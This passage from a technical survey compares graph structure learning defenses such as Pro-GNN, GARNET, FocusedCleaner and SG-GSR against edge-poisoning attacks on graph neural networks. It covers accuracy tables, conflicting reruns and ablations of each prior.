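Learning the graph helped more when the input graph was worse. When Kim and Jang randomly rewired 10% of Cora's edges, it added 0.56 points beyond the effect of the schedule. When they rewired 75%, it added 5.37 points, while the schedule's contribution leveled off near 3.7 points. They could not divide up Pro-GNN's gain this way because Pro-GNN had no gain on clean Cora, where it scored 3.66 points below the ordinary GCN.

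### Longer paths as evidence for an edge

Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring High-Order Structure for Robust Graph Structure Learning*, kept all of Pro-GNN's priors and changed the graph that $S$ has to stay close to. In place of $\|A-S\|_F^2$, their objective has

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\eta_k\|\hat S-\hat A^k\|_F^2,$$

where $\hat S$ and $\hat A$ are the matrices after the GCN's normalization and $K=3$. The $k=1$ term is Pro-GNN's distance term in normalized form. For larger $k$, entry $(i,j)$ of $\hat A^k$ adds up the weights of all walks of $k$ steps from node $i$ to node $j$. Two papers with many shared neighbors get a high value in $\hat A^2$, whether or not an attacker has touched the direct link between them.

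The earlier example, with two groups of three nodes and a false edge between nodes 3 and 4, shows the effect. The false edge's weight falls from 0.25 in $\hat A$ to 0.125 in $\hat A^2$, because every two-step walk between its endpoints must use a self-link. The weight of the genuine edge between nodes 1 and 3 falls only from 0.289 to 0.265, because node 2 provides another route. However, $\hat A^2$ also gives a weight of 0.07 to pairs such as 3 and 5, which are two steps apart only because of the false edge. $\hat A^3$ is less selective, giving 0.146 to the false edge and 0.261 to the genuine one.

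The method therefore assumes that genuinely linked nodes tend to share neighbors. If two linked nodes share no neighbor, $\hat A^2$ multiplies the weight of their edge by $1/\tilde d_i+1/\tilde d_j$, where $\tilde d_i$ and $\tilde d_j$ are their link counts including self-links. This factor depends only on the link counts, so it does not distinguish a false edge between such nodes from a genuine citation.

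The new terms also overlap with the low-rank prior. Yang and colleagues prove that the eigenvalues of $\hat A$ lie between −1 and 1, so raising $\hat A$ to a power shrinks the small ones most. This makes $\hat A^2$ and $\hat A^3$ closer to low-rank than $\hat A$, so fitting $S$ to them pushes $S$ toward low rank, as the nuclear norm does.

The researchers tested the method against Metattack, Nettack and random edges, none of which was optimized against it. With 25% of edges changed by Metattack, it scored 71.5% on Cora against 69.7% for Pro-GNN, and 83.0% on Polblogs against 63.2%. Blogs in Polblogs average about 27 links, so shared neighbors carry much more information there than on Cora. When the researchers fitted $S$ to one power of $\hat A$ at a time, the first power worked best at low perturbation rates and higher powers did better at high rates.

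### Rebuilding a sparse graph from a few eigenvectors

Deng, Li and colleagues (2022) argued in *GARNET* that low-rank defenses remove too much of the graph's genuine structure. Keeping 50 singular values of Cora's adjacency matrix, for example, gives a matrix of far lower rank than the clean graph's. The low-rank matrix is also dense, which rules out large graphs. GARNET uses the leading part of the spectrum only to give each node a position in space, then builds a new sparse graph from those positions.

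It starts from the normalized Laplacian $I-D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$ of the received graph. Let $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_r$ be its $r$ smallest eigenvalues, with $r$ around 50, and let $v_1,\dots,v_r$ be their eigenvectors. GARNET forms the matrix

$$V=\left[\sqrt{|1-\lambda_1|}\,v_1,\ \dots,\ \sqrt{|1-\lambda_r|}\,v_r\right],$$

and row $V_i$ is the position of node $i$. If the leading eigenvalues of the normalized adjacency matrix are not negative, $VV^\top$ is exactly its best rank-$r$ approximation, so $V$ holds the same information as a truncated singular value decomposition.

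GARNET then links each node to its $k$ nearest neighbors in this space, with $k$ around 50, to form a base graph. To justify this step, Deng and colleagues state a theorem that the squared distances $\|V_i-V_j\|^2$ over all edges of a graph add up to at most $r/4$. As written, the theorem fails for a star with four leaves and $r=1$, where the sum is 0.5. It holds if each position is first divided by the square root of the node's degree, because an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ then contributes $\lambda(1-\lambda)$, which is at most ¼. Even the corrected theorem bounds only the total, so the base graph may miss some genuine edges.

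The base graph contains many unnecessary edges, and GARNET prunes them with a statistical model. It treats the columns of $V$ as samples from a Gaussian distribution whose inverse covariance matrix is a graph Laplacian plus a multiple of the identity. An edge is worth keeping if more weight on it would raise the likelihood of $V$. The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the weight of edge $(i,j)$ is approximately

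$$\|U_i-U_j\|^2-\tfrac1r\|V_i-V_j\|^2,$$

where $U$ contains node positions computed from the base graph. GARNET deletes edges for which the ratio of $\|U_i-U_j\|^2$ to $\|V_i-V_j\|^2$ falls below a threshold. The surviving edges join nodes that are close in the received graph's spectrum but would be poorly connected in the base graph without a direct link.

GARNET builds the graph without using the classifier, then trains an ordinary network on it. Jin and colleagues argued against this two-stage approach. GARNET also drops the feature-smoothness penalty, so it can be used on heterophilous graphs, where most links join nodes of different classes. The user can still add features to $V$ before the nearest-neighbor search.

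The low-rank prior now depends on the assumption that an attack barely changes the leading eigenvectors, and the star argument supports this assumption only for Nettack.

Most of the tests used transferred attacks, with Nettack and Metattack on smaller graphs and GR-BCD, a more scalable attack, on two large ones. Deng and colleagues found it difficult to optimize an adaptive attack because the nearest-neighbor search has no derivative. Instead they used LowBlow, Entezari and colleagues' attack on large singular values, and GARNET remained more accurate than the other defenses in that test. LowBlow targets GARNET's main assumption but doesn't account for the nearest-neighbor search or the pruning. The missing derivative is a weak argument for robustness, since an attacker could try an approximate gradient, like the one LDS uses for its random edges.

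### Deleting edges around suspected victims

*FocusedCleaner* (Zhu, Tong and colleagues, 2022) aims to find the edges that the attacker added, with better classification as a by-product. It scores a cleaning method by the overlap between the edges the attacker added and the edges the method deleted, which is the number of edges in both sets divided by the number in either set.

The changes to a graph that raise accuracy can differ from those that raise overlap. Zhu and colleagues ran GASOLINE, an earlier method that improves a graph by solving a two-level problem like the one in LDS, on a version of Cora poisoned by Metattack. GASOLINE mostly added edges to compensate for the damage, which gave zero overlap and 62.3% accuracy. When they allowed it only to delete edges, overlap rose to 27.7% and accuracy to 74.1%.

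FocusedCleaner only deletes edges, one at a time. In each round, it trains a simplified GCN on the current graph, and a detector marks the nodes that look like victims of the attack. FocusedCleaner then differentiates a loss back through training, as Metattack does, but considers only edges that touch a suspected victim. Of these, it deletes the edge whose removal should lower the loss most.

The loss leaves out the suspected victim nodes because the GCN's predictions for them are unreliable. It relies on validation labels at first and gradually gives more weight to the GCN's predictions for unlabeled nodes as the graph gets cleaner. It also includes the feature-smoothness term, the only one of Pro-GNN's priors that FocusedCleaner keeps.

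One version of the detector looks for outliers by measuring how much each node differs from its neighbors in features and predicted class. The other trains a model to predict links and marks any node that has an improbable link. The link predictor does poorly by itself. On Cora with a 10% attack, deleting its suspects directly gave an overlap of 12.7%, compared with 44.4% when it guided FocusedCleaner.

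The defender also has to decide how many edges to delete. Zhu and colleagues deleted 10% of the edges in the poisoned graph, whatever the size of the attack. At a 5% perturbation rate on Cora, the version with the link predictor had an overlap of 29.2%, meaning it deleted roughly 180 of about 250 false edges, along with about 350 genuine ones. Overlap was generally highest when the number of deletions matched the number of false edges, a number a real defender would not know.

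FocusedCleaner was tested against Metattack and MinMax, which optimizes edge changes as continuous values before converting them back into edges. Neither attack was adapted to FocusedCleaner.

### Training on the edges that look clean

A defender can also train an edge classifier on the poisoned graph, with existing edges as positive examples and randomly chosen unlinked pairs as negative ones. This training is self-supervised, since it needs no labels, but it treats false edges as positive examples. *Self-Guided Robust Graph Structure Refinement* (In et al., 2024) introduces SG-GSR, which deals with this problem by training only on edges that are likely to be genuine.

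SG-GSR measures how similar each edge's endpoints are in their features and in their node2vec embeddings, which are close together if random walks tend to visit both nodes. An edge enters the training graph only if it ranks high on both measures. On Cora with 25% of edges changed by Metattack, when the training graph kept 40% of the edges, about 95% of those were clean.

However, a GNN trained on this subgraph was much less accurate than one trained on the clean graph, because the selection also discards many genuine edges. SG-GSR therefore adds new edges between nodes that are similar in features or position and have similar predicted classes. The selection underrepresents nodes with few links. To correct for this, SG-GSR groups the edges by whether their endpoints have many or few links and computes a separate loss for each group.

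The edge classifier is part of a graph attention network, which computes a weight for each edge from its endpoints. After training, SG-GSR applies this network to the whole poisoned graph. False edges should then get low weights, and genuine edges left out of the training graph can still contribute.

The node2vec check makes SG-GSR less dependent on features than Pro-GNN, although it still relies on them. On Cora with 25% Metattack, adding random noise to the features lowered Pro-GNN's accuracy from 70.7% to 47.7% and SG-GSR's from 83.1% to 67.6%. In and colleagues also compared SG-GSR with STABLE, which randomly removes easily detected suspect edges to create versions of the graph, then learns node representations from them. They argue that STABLE loses too much structure because many of the removed edges are genuine.

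The main experiments on SG-GSR used Metattack, Nettack, noisy features and simulated fraud on two graphs of Amazon products, where fake reviews create false links. None of these attacks was adaptive. On the fraud graphs, SG-GSR beat the best other method by only 0.4 and 0.6 points.

### Pruning and rebuilding in 2025 and 2026

Jia, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *KCES*, prune edges without training a classifier first. They start from the theory of very wide two-layer networks, which behave like kernel methods and so depend on the data through a matrix of similarities between nodes. Let $\tilde x_i$ be the normalized features of node $i$ after one round of averaging over its neighbors. The similarity matrix $H$ and the complexity score $C$ are

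$$H_{ij}=\frac{\tilde x_i^\top\tilde x_j\big(\pi-\arccos(\tilde x_i^\top\tilde x_j)\big)}{2\pi},\qquad C=\frac{2\,y^\top H^{-1}y}{N}.$$

The vector $y$ contains provisional labels from k-means clustering, so KCES doesn't need true labels. $C$ tends to be low when nodes with similar averaged features share a label. The researchers prove that, under their assumptions, the test error is at most $\sqrt C$ plus a term that shrinks as the graph grows. KCES gives each edge $(i,j)$ the score $|C-C_{-(i,j)}|$, where $C_{-(i,j)}$ is the complexity without that edge. It then deletes a fixed share of the edges, starting with those that have the highest scores.

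The theory gives this rule limited support. The score uses an absolute value, so an edge whose removal makes the problem harder can score as high as one whose removal makes it easier. Jia and colleagues prove a bound on the test error after a deletion, but it grows with the edge's score, so it does not show that deleting high-scoring edges helps. The rule rests on their empirical finding that attacks create more high-scoring edges. They present KCES as free of heuristic assumptions about graphs, but it assumes that the most influential edges are usually the false ones. Their experiments cover Metattack, MinMax, Nettack, random changes and DICE, which deletes edges within classes and adds edges between them.

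*GADPN* (Deng and Liu, 2026) uses the truncated singular value decomposition of Entezari and colleagues, but chooses the rank by Bayesian optimization instead of fixing it in advance. It quickly trains a model at each rank it tries, measures the validation accuracy, and uses the results so far to choose the next rank. This keeps the number of trials small.

GADPN then removes a random fraction of the edges and estimates how the singular values would shift if those edges were put back. The idea comes from link prediction, where a link counts as predictable if removing it hardly changes the network's structure. For a symmetric matrix with eigenvectors $x_i$, a small change $\Delta A$ shifts the $i$-th eigenvalue by about $x_i^\top\Delta A\,x_i$. Deng and Liu extend this estimate to singular values so that it also works on directed graphs. They designed GADPN mainly for noisy graphs, missing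 links and low homophily, and secondarily for adversarial edges.

*Training Robust Graph Neural Networks by Modeling Noise Dependencies* (Yoon et al., 2025) continues the work on joint learning. It introduces DA-GNN for cases where one kind of error causes others. In the paper's example, a user with a fake profile attracts irrelevant followers, and these false links then lead to wrong community labels.

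Like LDS, DA-GNN draws each edge of a hidden clean graph at random. It sets the probability of an edge to the cosine similarity of the two nodes' learned representations, with negative values set to zero, instead of storing a free parameter for every pair. DA-GNN learns these representations together with the classifier and a model of how the observed features, links and labels arose. Extra penalties favor links between nodes with similar surroundings and similar predicted classes. DA-GNN considers only the edges of a candidate graph chosen in advance, to avoid comparing all pairs in every round.

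### Priors and tests compared

| Method | Kept from Pro-GNN's priors | Added assumption | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDS | None; it predates Pro-GNN | Validation labels can identify useful edges | Missing edges, no attacker |
| Higher-order method | All | Genuine links have short alternative routes | Transferred attacks, random edges |
| GARNET | Low rank, but only to position the nodes | Attacks barely change the leading eigenvectors | Transferred attacks, plus LowBlow, which targets low-rank defenses |
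| FocusedCleaner | Feature smoothness | Attackers mostly add edges, and victims differ from their neighbors | Transferred attacks |
| SG-GSR | Feature smoothness | Some genuine edges are recognizable in the poisoned graph | Transferred attacks, noisy features, simulated fraud |
| KCES | None | The most influential edges are usually false | Transferred attacks, random edges |
| GADPN | Low rank | Validation accuracy can identify the right rank | Benchmark graphs with high and low homophily |
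| DA-GNN | Feature smoothness, applied to learned representations | Errors in features cause errors in links and labels | Simulated and conventional noise |

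## Accuracy on graphs poisoned in advance

Most of the evidence for Pro-GNN and its successors comes from transferred attacks. Researchers poison a graph once, train several defenses on it and compare their accuracy on test nodes. Pro-GNN did very well in this comparison in 2020. Researchers who later repeated it got conflicting results, and several newer methods now score higher.

### The 2020 experiments

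Jin and colleagues randomly assigned 10% of nodes to training, 10% to validation and 80% to testing, and averaged each score over ten runs. They poisoned the graphs in three ways. Metattack changed up to 25% of the edges, in steps of 5 percentage points. Nettack made between one and five changes per target node. A random attack added false edges, up to as many as the graph originally had.

They compared Pro-GNN with the two older cleaning methods, Jaccard pruning and the truncated singular value decomposition (SVD). They also included a graph attention network (GAT) and RGCN, which represents each node as a Gaussian distribution and gives less weight to nodes with high variance. Pro-GNN-fs is Pro-GNN without the feature-smoothness term. These are the accuracies on Cora under Metattack, in percent:

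| Edges changed | GCN | GAT | RGCN | Jaccard | SVD | Pro-GNN-fs | Pro-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.5 | 84.0 | 83.1 | 82.1 | 80.6 | 83.4 | 83.0 |
| 5% | 76.6 | 80.4 | 77.4 | 79.1 | 78.4 | 82.8 | 82.3 |
| 10% | 70.4 | 75.6 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 71.5 | 77.9 | 79.0 |
| 15% | 65.1 | 69.8 | 66.8 | 71.0 | 66.7 | 76.0 | 76.4 |
| 20% | 59.6 | 59.9 | 59.3 | 65.7 | 58.9 | 68.8 | 73.3 |
| 25% | 47.5 | 54.8 | 50.5 | 60.8 | 52.1 | 56.5 | 69.7 |

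Pro-GNN gives up half a point on the clean graph and leads the GCN by 22 points at the highest rate. On Polblogs, which has no features, only Pro-GNN-fs applies:

| Edges changed | GCN | GAT | RGCN | SVD | Pro-GNN-fs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.7 | 95.4 | 95.2 | 95.3 | 93.2 |
| 5% | 73.1 | 83.7 | 74.3 | 89.1 | 93.3 |
| 10% | 70.7 | 76.3 | 71.0 | 81.2 | 89.4 |
| 15% | 65.0 | 68.8 | 67.3 | 68.1 | 86.0 |
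| 20% | 51.3 | 51.5 | 59.9 | 57.3 | 79.6 |
| 25% | 49.2 | 51.2 | 56.0 | 48.7 | 63.2 |

Here Pro-GNN-fs scores 2.5 points lower on the clean graph, and its advantage is largest in the middle of the attack range. At 25% it is not far above random guessing between two classes, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. On Pubmed, where Jin and colleagues used a less computationally demanding approximation of Metattack, Pro-GNN's accuracy fell by only half a point between the clean graph and the 25% attack.

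The Nettack experiments targeted test nodes with more than ten links. These nodes are unusually well connected, and five false links would still be a minority of their links. Pro-GNN was the most accurate method in most of these experiments. On Citeseer, with five changes per target, it scored 23 points above the GCN and 11 above the other defenses. It also beat every other method against random edges.

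Jin and colleagues tuned the defenses by loss and accuracy on the validation nodes. This is realistic because a defender would have those labels and could measure accuracy on the poisoned graph. They kept the GCN and GAT at their default settings and tried six thresholds for Jaccard pruning and six ranks for the SVD. Pro-GNN has four penalty weights to tune, which gives it more room to fit the validation set. But the published settings do not vary with the perturbation rate, so its advantage at high rates doesn't come from retuning at each rate.

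### How much of the gain comes from ignoring edges

The table shows accuracy after Metattack has changed 25% of edges. The last column gives the share of Pro-GNN's gain over the GCN that the graph-free baseline achieves by discarding every edge.

| Graph | GCN | Graph-free | Pro-GNN | Share from discarding edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 47.5 | 62.1 | 69.7 | 66% |
| Citeseer | 56.9 | 63.8 | 69.0 | 57% |
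| Pubmed | 75.5 | 84.1 | 86.8 | 77% |
| Polblogs (Pro-GNN-fs) | 49.2 | 51.8 | 63.2 | 18% |

On the citation graphs, more than half of the reported accuracy gain can be achieved without structure learning. Pubmed is the extreme case, with features so informative that the GCN falls below the graph-free baseline when only 5% of edges are changed. Even on the clean graph, using the citations adds only about three points of accuracy.

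On Cora at a 25% perturbation rate, every method except the full Pro-GNN is less accurate than the baseline, which ignores the citations. Pro-GNN-fs, which omits the feature term, has an accuracy of 56.5%.

Pro-GNN still beats the baseline on all four graphs, so it must get something useful from the poisoned edges. Jin and colleagues also found that Pro-GNN gave false edges much lower weights than genuine ones on Pubmed and Polblogs. This is direct evidence that it can distinguish some false edges from genuine ones, at least when Metattack added the false edges.

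The baseline is fairly easy to beat, because an ordinary neural network on the features makes poor use of the unlabeled papers. In *OpenGSL*, a benchmark of thirteen structure learners, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2023) ran several of them on Cora with no citations. SLAPS builds its graph from the papers' words, so an attack on the citations cannot affect it. It reached 72.3%, against 59.0% for a GCN with no edges, and scored higher than Pro-GNN did on the graph with 25% of edges changed. The comparison with Pro-GNN is rough because Zhou and colleagues used all of Cora, while Jin and colleagues kept only the largest component. Zhou and colleagues also used the classic split with 20 labeled papers per topic, which gave SLAPS fewer labels than Pro-GNN had.

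### Reruns on Cora disagree

At least three other groups have run Pro-GNN on Cora with 20% of edges changed by Metattack. Deng and colleagues did so to test GARNET. *GSLB* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares structure learners on a common benchmark, and *β-GNN* (Aslan, Wiesner and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defense that mixes a graph neural network with a graph-free classifier.

| Test | GCN, clean | Pro-GNN, clean | GCN, 20% | Pro-GNN, 20% |
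|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | 83.5 | 83.0 | 59.6 | 73.3 |
| Deng and colleagues | 81.4 | 78.6 | 56.3 | 72.3 |
| Li and colleagues | 83.7 | 84.5 | 62.0 | 61.1 |
| Aslan and colleagues | 83.6 | 84.7 | 58.7 | 57.1 |

Deng and colleagues reproduced the benefit, with a gain of 16 points. In the other two reruns Pro-GNN did slightly worse than no defense.

On the clean graph, Pro-GNN is less accurate than the GCN in the tests where it protects against poisoning, but about a point more accurate in the two reruns where it fails. This would be expected if the penalties in those reruns were too weak, so that the learned graph stayed close to the poisoned one. In the test by Li and colleagues, Pro-GNN stays within two points of the GCN at every perturbation rate on Cora.

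Hyperparameters are the most likely reason. Deng and colleagues found Pro-GNN very sensitive to them, so they used the tuned settings that Jin and colleagues had published. Aslan and colleagues used the settings suggested with the DeepRobust library. This explanation is a guess based on the pattern of scores. If it is right, a defender needs well-chosen settings to get any protection.

Two papers from the previous section also give scores for Pro-GNN on Cora at 25%. The one by In and colleagues reports 70.7%, close to the original 69.7%. Yang and colleagues' figures for Cora and Polblogs match the originals to the first decimal, so they are probably reprinted and shouldn't count as a replication.

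The poisoned graphs differ between papers too. Metattack uses the training labels, so each poisoned graph is specific to one split, and researchers who draw a new split have to run the attack again. Deng and colleagues kept the original splits and ran the attacks with DeepRobust. Li and colleagues generated their own Metattack graphs. Aslan and colleagues took their Nettack graphs from the Pro-GNN and GARNET releases, but they still measured a different accuracy for Pro-GNN on Cora with five changes per target: 58.6%, compared with the 65.4% that Deng and colleagues measured.

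The resulting attacks vary a lot in strength. At a 20% rate on Polblogs, the undefended GCN scored 51.3% in the original experiments and 68.2% in those of Li and colleagues. The GCN in Li and colleagues' experiments also did better at 20% than at 15%, although a larger budget should lower its accuracy more. Repeated training runs on one poisoned graph do not capture this variation, so the standard deviations in these papers probably understate the uncertainty.

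Scores can therefore be compared only within a paper, and even those comparisons depend on the settings. On Cora at 20% perturbation, Jaccard pruning scored 65.7% in the original test, 8 points below Pro-GNN. It scored 70.7% in GSLB and 74.1% in the β-GNN paper, which put it 10 and 17 points above Pro-GNN.

Retuning at each attack rate does not seem to explain any of these results. Deng and colleagues tuned the other defenses against a small attack and kept those settings for larger ones. Aslan and colleagues tuned the ordinary graph neural networks only on clean graphs, so that the settings could not adapt to the attack.

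### Where Pro-GNN ranks now

With good settings, Pro-GNN is still much better than an undefended GCN on graphs poisoned by Metattack, but it no longer leads. In the GSLB comparison it is near the bottom on two graphs out of three. These are the accuracies with 20% of edges changed:

| Method | Cora | Citeseer | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| STABLE | 76.4 | 71.9 | 87.4 |
| SUBLIME | 75.3 | 72.6 | 92.6 |
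| Jaccard | 70.7 | 67.8 | 69.2 |
| GRCN | 69.5 | 69.4 | 71.7 |
| SimPGCN | 69.1 | 70.1 | 63.6 |
| IDGL | 67.2 | 61.2 | 71.6 |
| GCN | 62.0 | 57.5 | 68.2 |
| Pro-GNN | 61.1 | 57.5 | 73.6 |

GRCN and IDGL are structure learners that compute edges from the similarity of learned node representations, and SimPGCN is a GCN variant designed to preserve similarity between nodes. STABLE and SUBLIME, which are clearly the most accurate, both learn the graph without labels. SUBLIME trains node representations to agree between the learned graph and a second, slowly changing "anchor" graph. Li and colleagues suggest that such methods do well because they avoid unreliable label signals, which is consistent with the earlier doubt about the classifier's gradient.

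On Polblogs, poisoning lowers SUBLIME's accuracy by less than three points, so the poisoned graph must still contain nearly all the information needed to classify the blogs.

Zhou and colleagues found a similar ranking among the top methods when they poisoned Cora and Citeseer with Metattack and random edges. Most of the structure learners they tested lost accuracy more slowly than the GCN, and SUBLIME did especially well. Like Kim and Jang, they found a loss of accuracy on clean Cora, where Pro-GNN scored 80.3% and the GCN 82.0%.

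In the GARNET tests on Cora with 20% of edges changed, Pro-GNN came a close second among defenses built on a GCN, with 72.3% against GARNET's 73.9%. On Pubmed it came third, behind GARNET and the truncated SVD. Under Nettack with five changes per target, GARNET scored 86.1% on Pubmed, the SVD 79.6% and Pro-GNN 71.9%. Deng and colleagues used a truncated decomposition for Pro-GNN on Pubmed because the full version was too slow. With 20% of Pubmed's edges changed by Metattack, this version of Pro-GNN scored 83.9%, about the same as the original graph-free baseline.

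β-GNN is the simplest of the recent competitors. It trains a graph neural network and a graph-free classifier together and outputs

$$\hat y=\beta\,\hat y_{\text{GNN}}+(1-\beta)\,\hat y_{\text{features}},$$

where $\beta$ is a single learned weight. When the edges become unreliable, training should lower $\beta$. On Cora with 20% of edges changed, the graph-free classifier scored 63.3% by itself, the GCN 58.7% and the mixture 68.6%. Aslan and colleagues report 74.8% in their comparison with other defenses, but for that they replaced the GCN with GPRGNN, a network that learns how much weight to give to neighbors at each distance. GPRGNN scored 69.2% with no defense. Pro-GNN, at 57.1%, had the weaker GCN underneath, although β-GNN beats it by 11 points with a GCN too.

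### Graphs with richer text

*Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (Lei, Yi and colleagues, 2025) used the language model RoBERTa to turn each node's raw text into features, instead of only recording which words appear. Its ten datasets include citation networks, web pages, social networks and online shopping.

For the poisoning tests, they used three random splits in the same 10/10/80 proportions and tuned each method on the validation nodes. They used a heuristic attack to change 30% of the edges in the eight datasets small enough for it. They then ranked the methods by accuracy under attack and by relative loss of accuracy, averaging each method's results over the datasets where it ran successfully.

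Spectral networks, including GPRGNN, APPNP and EvenNet, did best. They combine information from neighborhoods of different sizes, and two of these three have no special defense. Lei and colleagues call the results for structure learners such as Pro-GNN promising but consider the computation they require a serious practical limitation. So Pro-GNN remains competitive here, against a different attack and with much better features than in 2020.

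Better features also improved some old methods. With RoBERTa's features, GNNGuard, which filters out links between dissimilar nodes, was among the best defenses against evasion attacks. Its ranking fell sharply when the attacker changed the text and left the edges alone. Pro-GNN may have this weakness too, since its smoothness term uses the features to assess the edges. Jin and colleagues could not have detected it in their tests because they assumed that the attacker leaves the features untouched.

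### What one poisoned graph can establish

Write $\mathrm{acc}(f,A)$ for the test accuracy of method $f$ after training on graph $A$. The worst case within the attacker's budget is

$$R(f)=\min_{A\in\Phi(A_0)}\mathrm{acc}(f,A).$$

A transferred attack supplies one graph $A_t$ from $\Phi(A_0)$, so the measured accuracy is $R(f)+s(f)$, where the slack $s(f)$ is at least zero. The measured advantage of a defense $d$ over the GCN $g$ is then

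$$\big[R(d)-R(g)\big]+\big[s(d)-s(g)\big].$$

The first bracket is the real improvement in the worst case, and the second depends on how well the attack fits each model. The attacker optimized $A_t$ against a simplified GCN, so the slack is probably smaller for the GCN than for the defense, which makes the measured advantage too large. The test cannot separate the two brackets, and defenses may rank differently on $A_t$ than in the worst case.

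In the GARNET tests on Cora at 20% perturbation, replacing the GCN with an undefended GPRGNN raised accuracy from 56.3% to 74.3%, a bigger gain than Pro-GNN gave the GCN. Some of this gain may be real robustness, given how well spectral networks did on text-attributed graphs, but some may come from using a model that the attacker had not optimized against.

The ranking of methods can reverse when the graph is poisoned in a different way. With GPRGNN as the underlying network, Pro-GNN was 2 points more accurate than no defense under Metattack on Cora. Under LowBlow, which changes the same share of edges but acts on the large singular values, Pro-GNN scored 69.9%, compared with 74.8% for the undefended GPRGNN. STABLE ranked first in the GSLB comparison on Cora under Metattack, but Li and colleagues found it weak when they added edges at random.

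A high score on $A_t$ therefore shows resistance to one known pattern of damage at one strength. A low score is more informative, because accuracy under the worst-case attack can be no higher. The two failed reruns are good evidence that Pro-GNN with those settings is not robust, whatever caused them to fail.

The attack also has to be strong enough to separate the methods. Lei and colleagues left Metattack out of their main comparison after finding that it was often too weak or transferred poorly. In those cases, the ranking mostly reflects clean accuracy. The GSLB scores support this finding. On Cora at 5%, all eight methods are within 2.7 points of each other, with Pro-GNN third and SUBLIME last. At 20%, SUBLIME is second and Pro-GNN is last.

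### Attackers who do not know the defense

Proponents of these defenses can reply that the worst case is the wrong standard, because real attackers seldom know which defense they face. For this reason, Lei and colleagues test mainly against transferred attacks. Their attacker has the defender's data but not the model, and the defender can deploy a custom model.

The reply is reasonable when the defender keeps the model private and attackers use standard tools. It is weaker for a popular defense with public code. An attacker who suspects Pro-GNN is in use can download the code and practice attacking it, and the attack only has to work against the few defenses the attacker considers likely.

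The attacker in the standard test knows almost everything except the defense. Metattack needs the whole graph, all the features and the training labels, and at a 25% rate on Cora it changes about 1,270 edges anywhere in the network. Few real attackers would have that much access, so the scores are also a poor estimate of what an ordinary fraudster with a few fake accounts could do.

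## What each prior contributes

The comparisons so far test Pro-GNN as a whole. Jin and colleagues switched terms off, varied their weights and separated graph learning from classifier training to find out which parts produce the gains. Their attacks were not adapted to the defense, so the results show what each part does against edges like those Metattack produces.

### One penalty at a time

Jin and colleagues built four reduced versions of Pro-GNN, each keeping the distance term and one other term, and ran them on poisoned copies of Cora and Citeseer. The version with the nuclear norm did best of the four, second only to the full method, and the one with feature smoothness also beat the undefended GCN by a wide margin. The sparsity penalty made little difference except under heavy poisoning. The classifier's loss became less effective as the perturbation rate rose.

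The sparsity result matches what the formulas predict. On its own, this penalty can only make the GCN rely less on neighbors in general, which helps when the graph is so bad that discarding it would also help. But the penalty would have to be large to have this effect. At $\alpha=0.064$, the largest value in the sensitivity tests, every edge would keep 97% of its weight and the GCN's averages would hardly change.

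The result for the classifier's loss supports the earlier doubt about how well its gradient can remove false edges.

A term that works well alone may still add little to the others, so it also matters how accuracy changes when one term is removed. Pro-GNN-fs is Pro-GNN without the feature smoothness term. The table shows how many points of accuracy that term adds under Metattack.

| Edges changed | Cora | Citeseer |
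|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| 5% | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| 10% | +1.1 | +0.1 |
| 15% | +0.4 | +1.2 |
| 20% | +4.5 | +3.8 |
| 25% | +13.2 | +2.6 |

The feature term barely affects accuracy until the attack is heavy. On Pubmed, it never changes accuracy by more than 0.1 points, even though Pubmed has the most informative features of the three datasets.

This pattern may explain two findings about damaged features that seem to conflict. Li and colleagues replaced random features with zeros and found that Pro-GNN held up better than learners that compute edges from features. When In and colleagues added noise to the features of a heavily poisoned version of Cora, Pro-GNN lost 23 points. Pro-GNN seems to depend on good features mainly when the edges are bad.

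### Where the parameter sweeps fail

Jin and colleagues also varied one weight at a time in the full method, on Cora with 10% of edges changed by Metattack.

| Weight | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$, sparsity | 0.00025 to 0.064 | Moderate values help, large ones do great harm |
| $\beta$, nuclear norm | 0 to 5 | The right value adds more than 10%; too little or too much hurts |
| $\gamma$, classifier's loss | 0.0625 to 16 | The right value helps, with no comparable harm at the top |
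| $\lambda$, feature smoothness | 1.25 to 320 | Moderate values help, large ones do great harm |

They attribute the failures at large $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ to a poor estimate of the graph, which becomes empty in the limit. This explanation is incomplete for $\alpha$, since a graph that has lost 3% of its weight is far from empty. The interaction with the other penalties probably matters, and varying one penalty's weight at a time cannot reveal it.

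The result for $\beta$ is the best evidence that the nuclear norm is essential. Full Pro-GNN scored 79.0% in this setting, so without the nuclear norm it would score around 70%, about the same as the undefended GCN. That is hard to reconcile with the first experiment, in which feature smoothness alone did much better than the GCN. The discrepancy may arise because the other weights had been tuned with the nuclear norm in place.

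Low rank helps less as a one-time cleaning step. On Cora with 20% of edges changed, Aslan and colleagues measured 58.7% accuracy for the GCN, 61.5% after a truncated SVD and 74.1% after Jaccard pruning, which uses node features. The benefit of the SVD also varies widely between papers. At the same rate, Jin and colleagues found a loss of 0.6 points, while *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2021) reports a gain of 16. The nuclear norm's first place in the ablation, which came from gradual shrinkage inside Pro-GNN, therefore doesn't show that low rank is the best prior in general.

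### Joint or two-stage learning

To test joint learning, Jin and colleagues built a version that first learns the graph from the penalties and then trains a GCN on it. These are the accuracies on Cora under Metattack:

| Edges changed | GCN, no defense | Two-stage | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 76.6 | 73.7 | 82.3 |
| 15% | 65.1 | 75.4 | 76.4 |
| 25% | 47.5 | 70.6 | 69.7 |

Joint learning adds almost 9 points at the lowest rate. At 15% the difference is about the size of the standard deviations, and at 25% the two-stage version is slightly ahead. On this evidence, joint learning helps only when the attack is light, although Jin and colleagues conclude more generally that it helps defend against attacks. It cannot explain the large gain over the GCN at 25%, because the two-stage version gains 23 points without joint learning.

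The two-stage version does worse at 5% than at 15%, and at 5% it does worse than no defense. Its penalties probably remove a lot of genuine structure along with the false edges, which does the most harm when the graph is nearly clean. The classifier's loss can limit this damage by opposing changes that hurt predictions on labeled nodes. This would also explain why the loss alone was useful only at low rates.

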